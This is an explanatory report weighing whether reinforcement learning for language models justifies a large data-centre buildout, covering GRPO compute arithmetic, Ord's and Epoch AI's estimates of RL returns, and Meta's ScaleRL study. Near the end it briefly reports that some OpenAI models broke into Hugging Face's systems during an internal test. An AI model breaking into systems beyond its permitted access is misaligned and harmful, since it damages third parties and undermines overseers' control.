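# Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: The Case For and Against a Large Capital Buildout

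## How reinforcement learning uses computing power, and what a buildout pays for

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with a program or a second model, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers had long used RL to build systems that play games such as chess and Go. Its large-scale use to improve language models' reasoning began with o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 after training it on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Other developers followed. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 RL made up most of the work of Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models.

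Over the same period, AI companies committed very large sums to data centres, chips and power supply before earning the income these are meant to bring in. Whether RL is a good reason for this buildout depends first on how RL uses chips.

### From pretraining to a reinforcement learning step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true next tokens more probable. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power ("compute"), and Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this pattern held across eight orders of magnitude in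 early experiments. Developers could therefore estimate what a larger model would achieve before they paid for it.

RL starts with a pretrained model. Most published work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. One GRPO training step works as follows.

1. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a group of separate attempts at it, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
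2. A program scores every rollout, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. If 16 of 64 rollouts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The software changes the parameters so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and those in below-average rollouts less so, within a limit on how far one step can push. The changed model then moves on to new tasks.

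An older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional model to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory but requires many rollouts of each task. If all 64 rollouts fail, or all succeed, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task, even though the rollouts used as much computing power as any others.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. According to Wolfe, running a model with N active parameters on one token takes about 2N FLOP. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which in some designs are a fraction of the total. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, because it requires a forward pass through the model and then a backward pass that takes twice as much compute. In RL, the model generates each token before training on it, so the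 total is about 8N FLOP per token.

If a model with 30 billion active parameters generates a group of 64 rollouts for one task, each 20,000 tokens long, it produces 1.28 million tokens. Generating them takes about 0.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and training on them takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, so each group takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total. The table compares this with other uses of the same model, using round numbers chosen for illustration.

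| Use of the model | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to a user | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| One RL task, 64 rollouts | 1.28 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| RL run of 1,000 steps, 128 tasks a step | 164 billion | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

The RL run in the table uses about 2% as much compute as pretraining, and early real runs used a similarly small share. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) The method itself doesn't limit RL to such a small share. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a run's sampling compute by multiplying rollouts per problem, problems per batch and number of steps. A developer can increase all three, as well as the length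 of each rollout. If the developer in the table used ten times as many problems per batch and ran ten times as many steps, RL would use twice as much compute as pretraining.

### Why the chips run below capacity

By this count, generating the rollouts takes a quarter of the arithmetic, but it usually takes more than half of the time. *DORA* (2026), which describes an RL training system, reports that rollouts take up 50–80% of the duration of a step, and *NgramRL* (2026) notes that they can exceed 70%.

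Writing rollouts uses a chip's arithmetic capacity less efficiently than learning from them because the chip must read the parameters from memory more often. When the model learns from a finished rollout, all the tokens are already there, so the chip can load the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must read the parameters again for every new token and does very little arithmetic with them each time. Writing many rollouts at once helps because they can share each reading of the parameters. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, calculates in its chapter *All About Transformer Inference* that Google's TPU v5e chip must run about 240 sequences at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. Even then, the chip must also read a separate record of the tokens so far (the KV cache) for each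 sequence at every token, and sequences cannot share these readings.

The textbook works through a case close to the one above, a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 chips with 8,192 tokens of context per sequence. Generating one token for each sequence takes at least 2.5 milliseconds with four sequences and about 21 milliseconds with 256. On the textbook's figures, arithmetic takes up roughly 3% of that time in the small batch and less than a quarter in the large one. Rollouts of 20,000 tokens would end with caches more than twice as big as those in this example.

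Uneven rollout lengths waste more time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a theoretical speed of about 42 tokens a second for an Nvidia H100 chip that reads its whole memory for each token. At that speed, a 20,000-token rollout takes about eight minutes. Some rollouts take far longer than others, and most of the machines stand idle if the learning stage waits for the last one. Developers now mostly avoid the wait by generating rollouts while the model is learning. DeepSeek does this in nearly all its RL tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). However, part of a rollout may then come from an out-of-date version of the model, and the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that samples that are too old degrade learning. A moderate amount of overlap is still worthwhile. Khatri and colleagues compared two overlapping schemes and found that the one with less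 idle time reached about the same final score with less compute.

The amount of unused capacity is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed and RL 5–20%, but their appendix uses 1–10% for RL. At 5–20%, the 64-rollout task above would occupy one of the chips they model for between 26 and 104 minutes, compared with five minutes at peak speed. At their rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost between 65 cents and about five dollars. Comparing RL with pretraining in FLOP therefore understates RL's share of the bill, by a factor of about two or three if RL achieves 5–20% of peak speed and by considerably more if it achieves 1–10%.

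### How the economics differ from pretraining

Writing rollouts and answering customers are the same operation, called inference, so much of the hardware can do either. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi, 2025) points out that companies must size their serving clusters for peak demand, and reports that at least one laboratory uses the idle hours to generate training data. This flexibility removes some of the risk of building a data centre, because the owner can switch chips to serving users if RL stops being worthwhile, or to writing rollouts if users are slow to come. But both uses may decline together, since customers may lose interest in a developer whose training no longer improves its models.

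Reinforcement learning's hardware needs also overlap only partly with those of serving. Generating text depends on memory bandwidth, while updating the model depends on arithmetic speed, so the best chip for one may not be the best for the other. DeepSeek alternates the two on the same machines. Other systems, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes, run them in parallel on different hardware.

That separation makes RL less dependent on any single site. Pretraining can occupy tens of thousands of closely connected GPUs, while a machine that generates rollouts needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text and scores. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, on machines around the world. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes large jobs that use several clusters and types of chip because one cluster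 is too small. A forecast of heavy RL use therefore supports buying many chips, but does not show that they must all be on one giant campus. Patel and Kourabi expect pretraining to keep needing the largest sites, and leave open how far RL can be spread across sites.

The last difference is that somebody has to supply the tasks for RL, whereas pretraining uses text that people wrote for other reasons. An RL task consists of an instruction and a grader, and usually sits in an environment, which is the software in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade, give the example of a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests to see whether the model has fixed it. Tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about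 70% of the time. Developers therefore have to replace tasks as the model improves. Each task can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that cheaper ones provide weaker training signals.

Even a good task gives a model little information for the compute it uses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model gains about three bits from each token for most of pretraining, whereas a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit per rollout. In the worked example, 64 rollouts give at most 64 bits. The same compute used for pretraining would cover 1.7 million tokens and give about five million bits, some 80,000 times as much. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such ratios because some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always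 useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model afterwards, but pays for inference with every answer. In the table, the RL run requires as much arithmetic as 33 million answers, so a service with a million users would use that much on inference once each user had asked 33 questions.

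RL tends to raise the cost of both training and running a model, because it teaches models to write out long working before they answer. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while most of their gain in performance came from using about 30 times as many tokens per answer. The expense of those tokens recurs with every answer, so having more customers does not spread it out. RL added little to training costs only because it started so small. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

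Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the cost per use does not fall as usage grows, but argues that it falls over time. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the price. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models and that the decline could slow. The two arguments apply to different buyers, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. A buyer with a fixed job can wait for the price to drop, but one who always wants the strongest model pays the launch price again with each release.

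Developers also spend most of their chip budgets on things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A buildout pays for all of this as well as for serving customers, so the return on one RL run is not enough to judge whether the buildout is worthwhile.

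### The two claims

Much of the argument that the returns to RL justify a large buildout comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei*. Amodei says that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time, much as it did in pretraining, and he expects RL on a broad range of tasks to produce general ability, just as training on broad text did. Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise attribute the major gains of late 2025 to more RL compute. Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel) is doubtful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them beforehand to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and that the need to do so suggests they are not close to learning as people do.

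Even if Amodei is right about the technology, the claim still depends on timing. A developer orders its data centres a year or two ahead, and how much of that capacity earns money then depends on customer demand. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year expecting tenfold growth could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late.

The other claim is that narrow uses in which models learn from simulators, such as drug discovery, would justify only a small buildout. A simulator is a program that calculates the result of an action, so a model can practise without real experiments. Ord's view of RL gives this claim some support. RL has produced superhuman skill at single games, but DeepMind found that training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If RL mainly improves a model's skill in one field, a developer could stop paying for training once the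 model has nothing more to learn from that field's tasks.

If a narrow system starts from a general base model, its low cost depends on pretraining that somebody else paid for. Simulators also vary in how much computing power they need. Some run on a few ordinary processors, while Patel and Kourabi expect detailed ones to need hundreds of processors or GPUs of their own. Where no simulator is good enough, the model has to learn from laboratory experiments, and the speed of those experiments limits how many chips the training can use.

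## OpenAI's reasoning models: what ten times more reinforcement learning bought

Most of the public evidence on the effects of more RL comes from three OpenAI models: o1 (late 2024), o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The research behind them is older. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale this kind of training.

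Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of its gains came from post-training, meaning everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. If they are right, comparing these models comes close to a controlled experiment in which RL grew while pretraining stayed fixed. But they also report that OpenAI fed data from its RL work back into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL, and that this improved performance across the board. The later models therefore probably differed from o1 in their data and methods as well as in RL compute.

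The results were good enough for OpenAI to change its plans. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its larger predecessor, yet outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI achieved this by applying more RL to a smaller model. It is harder to tell how much each extra unit of RL compute contributed to the improvement.

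### Reading the o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. One plots the score against the RL compute used in training, and the other against the inference compute o1 used on the test. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range. The points on each chart lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points.

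Ord compared the slopes. With 100 times more RL, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times more inference, it rose from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so each step was worth about 16 points for RL and 30 for inference. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which gives an approximate formula:

score ≈ constant + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(RL compute)

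Under this formula, multiplying RL compute by some factor has the same effect as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. Ten times more RL therefore has about the same effect as 3.2 times more inference, and it takes 10,000 times more RL to match 100 times more inference. Rounding affects the estimate for the climb from 20% to 80%, which would need about 4,300 times more RL instead of 10,000 at 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The formula also assumes that the two effects are additive, which can't be confirmed from OpenAI's charts because each varies only one kind of compute.

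Ord finds nearly the same inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Scores for some other combinations of model and test level off before 80% or climb more slowly. He has much less evidence for the RL slope, because he knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI on any other benchmark.

Epoch AI's main complaint, in its February 2026 reply to Ord, was that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. OpenAI later showed a version with relative values that confirmed the hundredfold range, so the missing numbers matter less than the choice of training method. Epoch AI points to Meta's ScaleRL study, in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled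 in the same way, the gap Ord found between RL and inference would disappear, and 100 times more RL would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and that better and more varied tasks have probably improved the slope since.

### Testing the rule on o3 and GPT-5

Ord checked his rule against a chart from the launch of o3. The chart shows o1's training over a thousandfold increase in compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase. Across these four tenfold steps, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is an average of 15.5 points per step, very close to the slope he took from the o1 chart.

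OpenAI's presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart showed. In May 2025 Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if that compute covered all of its training.

The rule also predicts that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, will match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. Ord measured the distance between the two models' curves on OpenAI's chart and found a gap of about that size. He found the same threefold gap between GPT-5 and o3 on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

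The GPT-5 result cannot test Ord's rule, because OpenAI did not say how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Ord notes that the gap would fit another tenfold increase, but he is inferring that increase from the gap itself. For o3 the compute ratio is known, but OpenAI changed other things in the same months. Epoch AI's May 2025 article says that new data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, ten times more RL compute would by itself have saved fewer tokens than Ord's rule implies.

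Epoch AI's argument about progress in RL methods is a reason to expect models to keep improving even without more chips. Better methods also make chips more valuable by raising the return on each unit of compute. But the more of the improvement from o1 to GPT-5 came from methods, the weaker it is as evidence of the value of compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one scale, gives some evidence from outside OpenAI's own charts. In a November 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the best score on the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

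Many observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same one-off effect of large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic later. The data are sparse and don't show how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from longer answers. Still, they suggest that RL sped up improvement at two companies, and that OpenAI's faster pace then held roughly steady.

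### How much RL equals a new GPT generation

Ord's best-known figure, that RL would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, extrapolates further from the data. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates, by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023, suggest that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need six.

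Ord calls this an educated guess. One of the two estimates comes from experiments with board games, and any error in the RL slope has a large effect on the result. If RL's slope equaled inference's, as it would after the doubling described above, the requirement would drop from 1,000,000 times to 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 implies that RL compute is worth much more than Ord estimates. It estimates that with the methods introduced in late 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Under Ord's conversion, a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute matches a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so tripling RL would be worth only about 44% more pretraining (the cube root of 3 is 1.44). Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a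 developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. Much of the saving also comes from adopting a new method, which a developer can do only once, whereas Ord estimates the gain from adding compute afterward.

The two rates imply different ways to divide training compute between pretraining and RL. Suppose, for simplicity, that both improve the same abilities and that each adds to performance in proportion to the logarithm of its compute. A developer then does best by dividing compute in proportion to the two slopes. At Epoch AI's rate, it should use at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At Ord's, it should use a third as much, and RL would add about a third to the developer's gain each time it scales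 up its total compute. Some skills can only be learned through practice, however, so a developer that wants them will use more compute for RL than this calculation suggests.

Even on Ord's pessimistic conversion, RL scaling has been good value so far. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about 1,000,000 times while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his figures, this produced a gain equivalent to one GPT generation, which would have required 100 times as much pretraining compute. He is concerned that no developer can repeat this increase. Another 1,000,000-fold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's Colossus data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity production to train the model.

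### What the next tenfold increase costs

How much a tenfold increase in RL adds to total training compute depends on how much RL a developer already uses. Ord supposes that the move from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining, for a gain equivalent to using three times as many tokens per answer. If a developer already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the same tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

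A developer can judge whether such an increase is worthwhile by comparing it with letting the model think for three times as long. Tripling the tokens adds twice the compute currently used to serve the model. More RL therefore achieves the same improvement with less compute if it takes less than twice what the developer would otherwise use for serving over the model's lifetime. The last column of the table gives the break-even point. All amounts are multiples of pretraining compute.

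| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total | Lifetime serving compute at which more RL breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.045 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 0.45 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 4.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 45 |

Ord says that leading developers already spend more on deploying their models than on training them, so they easily meet the thresholds in the first two rows. A popular model could plausibly meet the third. If pretraining costs $200 million, going from parity to ten times parity costs $1.8 billion and breaks even when serving would otherwise cost $900 million. The next row costs $18 billion and breaks even at a serving bill of $9 billion. The real dollar thresholds are somewhat higher because chips run less efficiently during RL than during pretraining. Ord expects another jump or two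 in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The table supports his view that cheap scaling will end, but it also suggests that a company with enough customers could reasonably pay for one expensive step beyond that.

xAI seems to have reached parity first. In July 2025 its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with a bar for RL compute about as large as the one for pretraining. The result was unimpressive for the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked the algorithmic improvements other companies were using. One model cannot establish what more RL is worth, but Grok 4 does suggest that a developer can spend heavily on it without gaining a lead.

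Other companies had more room to scale reinforcement learning, though estimates of how much differ. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached parity with pretraining compute but were probably not far off. Kourabi and Patel give much lower figures. They put Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5% of pretraining compute when it launched, and said in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5%. Both developers could therefore still increase post-training tenfold with a modest rise in total training compute, about 43% for a developer starting at 5%.

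### Whether scarce information explains the slope

Ord attributes RL's poor returns to the shortage of information described earlier, because a pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit, however long the rollout. He works out both sides of the comparison in an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI).

For pretraining, he starts with the about 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and knowing the preceding text reduces it to about three for most of the training. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives three bits per token.

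For RL, he assumes that early reasoning models wrote at least 10,000 tokens per rollout and so gained at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agents doing long software tasks might write a million tokens, which reduces the gain to 0.000001 bits per token. These are maximums, reached only when the model succeeds half the time, because that is when the result is hardest to predict.

In GRPO, a single score nevertheless adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout, so one bit may affect 20,000 choices at once. The algorithm pushes all these choices in the same direction, including the mistakes in a rollout that happened to succeed, so the model doesn't get 20,000 bits of information. Training can separate good steps from lucky ones only by comparing many rollouts. But a model may not need much information to improve a great deal. If a base model can already check its work but rarely does, RL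 only has to make checking more common, which helps with every problem. Ord accepts that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that developers could give more than one bit per rollout by awarding partial credit.

His explanation also doesn't account for the flatter slope of RL's curve. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift right but keep the same slope. A flatter slope requires the information gained per FLOP to keep falling as training goes on.

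Longer rollouts could have that effect. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly linearly with the number of training steps. With that kind of growth, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. A developer could avoid this loss by limiting the length of rollouts, provided the model can still do long tasks afterwards.

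### Tasks that more thinking cannot solve

Recent models may keep improving when they work for much longer than they did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, describes two kinds of model. Suppose a developer trains a model on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens. One kind improves with longer working up to about that length and then stops improving. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. The other kind keeps improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and believes developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some fields. It probably works best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking.

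Tillman measures the effect from an amount of inference, N, chosen so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of training compute. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which extra inference stops helping. The "slope" is the improvement beyond N as a fraction of what the earlier trend would have predicted. If a model gained 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference up to N and 15 points for each tenfold increase after it, its slope would be 0.5.

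If compute extrapolation works well, developers might not need to spend as much on RL. A developer could train on tasks of moderate length, where each score takes fewer tokens, and still sell a model that works on much longer ones. Demand for inference would also increase, because customers would keep getting better results by paying for more of it. Both effects favour chips that can serve users over chips reserved for training. The evidence is still limited because only the developers know how much compute their models used on each task in training.

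In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI makes a related objection to his exchange rate, which is that more RL also lets models do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference. Its examples include many of the software tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Epoch AI agrees that where a model can solve a task at all, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. It says the returns to inference may be even better than Ord suggests, because he mostly leaves out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best.

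Ord's rule can't be used to value such tasks, because it describes the middle of the range, where the curves for old and new models run roughly parallel. If the old model levels off at 40%, extra tokens will not take it to 60%, so no amount of inference can substitute for the RL that gets the new model there. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models tend to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any price. These may be the most valuable gains for a buildout, because they let customers buy work that they could not buy before.

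Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer output. Harder tasks usually take more steps, and RL does not seem to fit more reasoning into each token. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model it probably came from on one set of mathematics problems. RL added 6 percentage points at a fixed output length, and writing up to 30 times as much added another 28.

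But a higher bill does not always mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference costs can rise because models spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same job, or because they are doing bigger jobs. A task that would take an engineer a week uses more tokens than one that takes ten minutes, but the customer compares its price with a week's pay. Ord held the problems fixed, so the thirtyfold increase he found is a rise in the cost of the same work. On METR's longer tasks, some of the extra tokens go to work that earlier models could not finish.

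### How quickly the cost falls

Epoch AI also replies to Ord that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. In its FrontierMath example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens at a high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million at a low one. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total price fell only threefold over eight months. That is about fivefold in a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range of five to ten.

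Prices are falling because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more concisely and find cheaper ways to run them, and because chips are improving. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a job that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it would, at the fastest rate of decline, cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. A later Epoch AI report, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster for AI than they did for any other transformative technology.

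This addresses Ord's worry about customers better than it addresses whether a buildout will be profitable. Users benefit when the price of a job drops from $50,000 to $500, but a company that bought chips expecting to charge $50,000 must then sell a hundred times as many jobs to earn the same revenue, or find new and harder jobs to sell. Falling costs therefore help justify a buildout only if demand grows at least as fast, and RL contributes to that growth mainly by producing models that can do work people will pay more for.

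### When RL growth was due to slow

In May 2025 Epoch AI tried to predict how long RL compute could keep growing rapidly. OpenAI had released o3 just four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. If developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, Epoch calculated, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

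The forecast depended on how much compute developers were already using for RL, which few had disclosed. Epoch AI's best reference point was an estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on RL for R1, costing around $1 million. That was about 20% of the cost of pretraining, well above the 3.75% reported for R1-Zero. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much as R1's RL. If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3, a developer starting from R1's level would reach that scale in about nine months.

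Other models made the starting point look less certain. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP of RL and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10²⁰, yet both did well on benchmarks. Both had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so their low figures are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier. They do show how little RL compute other developers need to follow an advance, which is a risk for whoever funds it. Epoch AI also quoted a January 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions.

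By September 2025 Epoch AI had moved its forecast of the slowdown somewhat later. It thought post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for "much more than a year", which put the slowdown around the autumn of 2026. The record since the first forecast is mixed. xAI's chart showed RL compute equal to pretraining compute within two months, Google was still far below that level that year, and the coding company Cursor later used more compute for RL than for pretraining on its Composer model. The underlying argument is sound, because RL compute cannot grow faster than a company's total compute for long. But developers reached the limit at different times, and nobody outside OpenAI can say when or whether it did.

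The GPT-6 generation has not settled the matter. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes an OpenAI research vice-president as saying the company pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It was OpenAI's largest training project so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

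Public accounts give a scale for Astra's pretraining but not for its RL. Because OpenAI increased pretraining as well, outsiders can no longer attribute the improvement to RL as they could when every model was built on GPT-4o. The same will be true of later models unless OpenAI publishes new training curves.

OpenAI intends to use more RL. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported on August 19, 2026 that the company had stopped RL training on its latest deployment models for two weeks to strengthen security, after some of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Smaller runs continued, but its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold. Astra came out about two weeks later, so that run very probably did not contribute to its scores.

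## Meta's ScaleRL study: can returns be predicted before the money is spent?

A developer that orders chips a year or two ahead has to guess what they will achieve. A scaling law improves that guess by using a formula fitted to small, cheap training runs to predict the result of a large one. If the law is reliable, a laboratory can compare designs without paying to run each at full size, and an investor can estimate what the next billion dollars is likely to buy.

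In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, follows a power law: each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The 2022 Chinchilla study, based on training more than 400 models, found that developers should increase model size and the amount of text in proportion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that these laws do not predict how well a model with a given pretraining budget will perform after post-training, and a buyer wants to know that too.

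Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining. Pretraining text stays the same, but in RL the model writes its own training data, which changes as it learns. Developers usually measure the share of problems the model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Training recipes also differed between laboratories, and some that did well in short runs broke down in long ones.

### The experiment

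In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues tried to establish the missing scaling law for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. Their law predicts the pass rate, which is the average share of these attempts that are correct.

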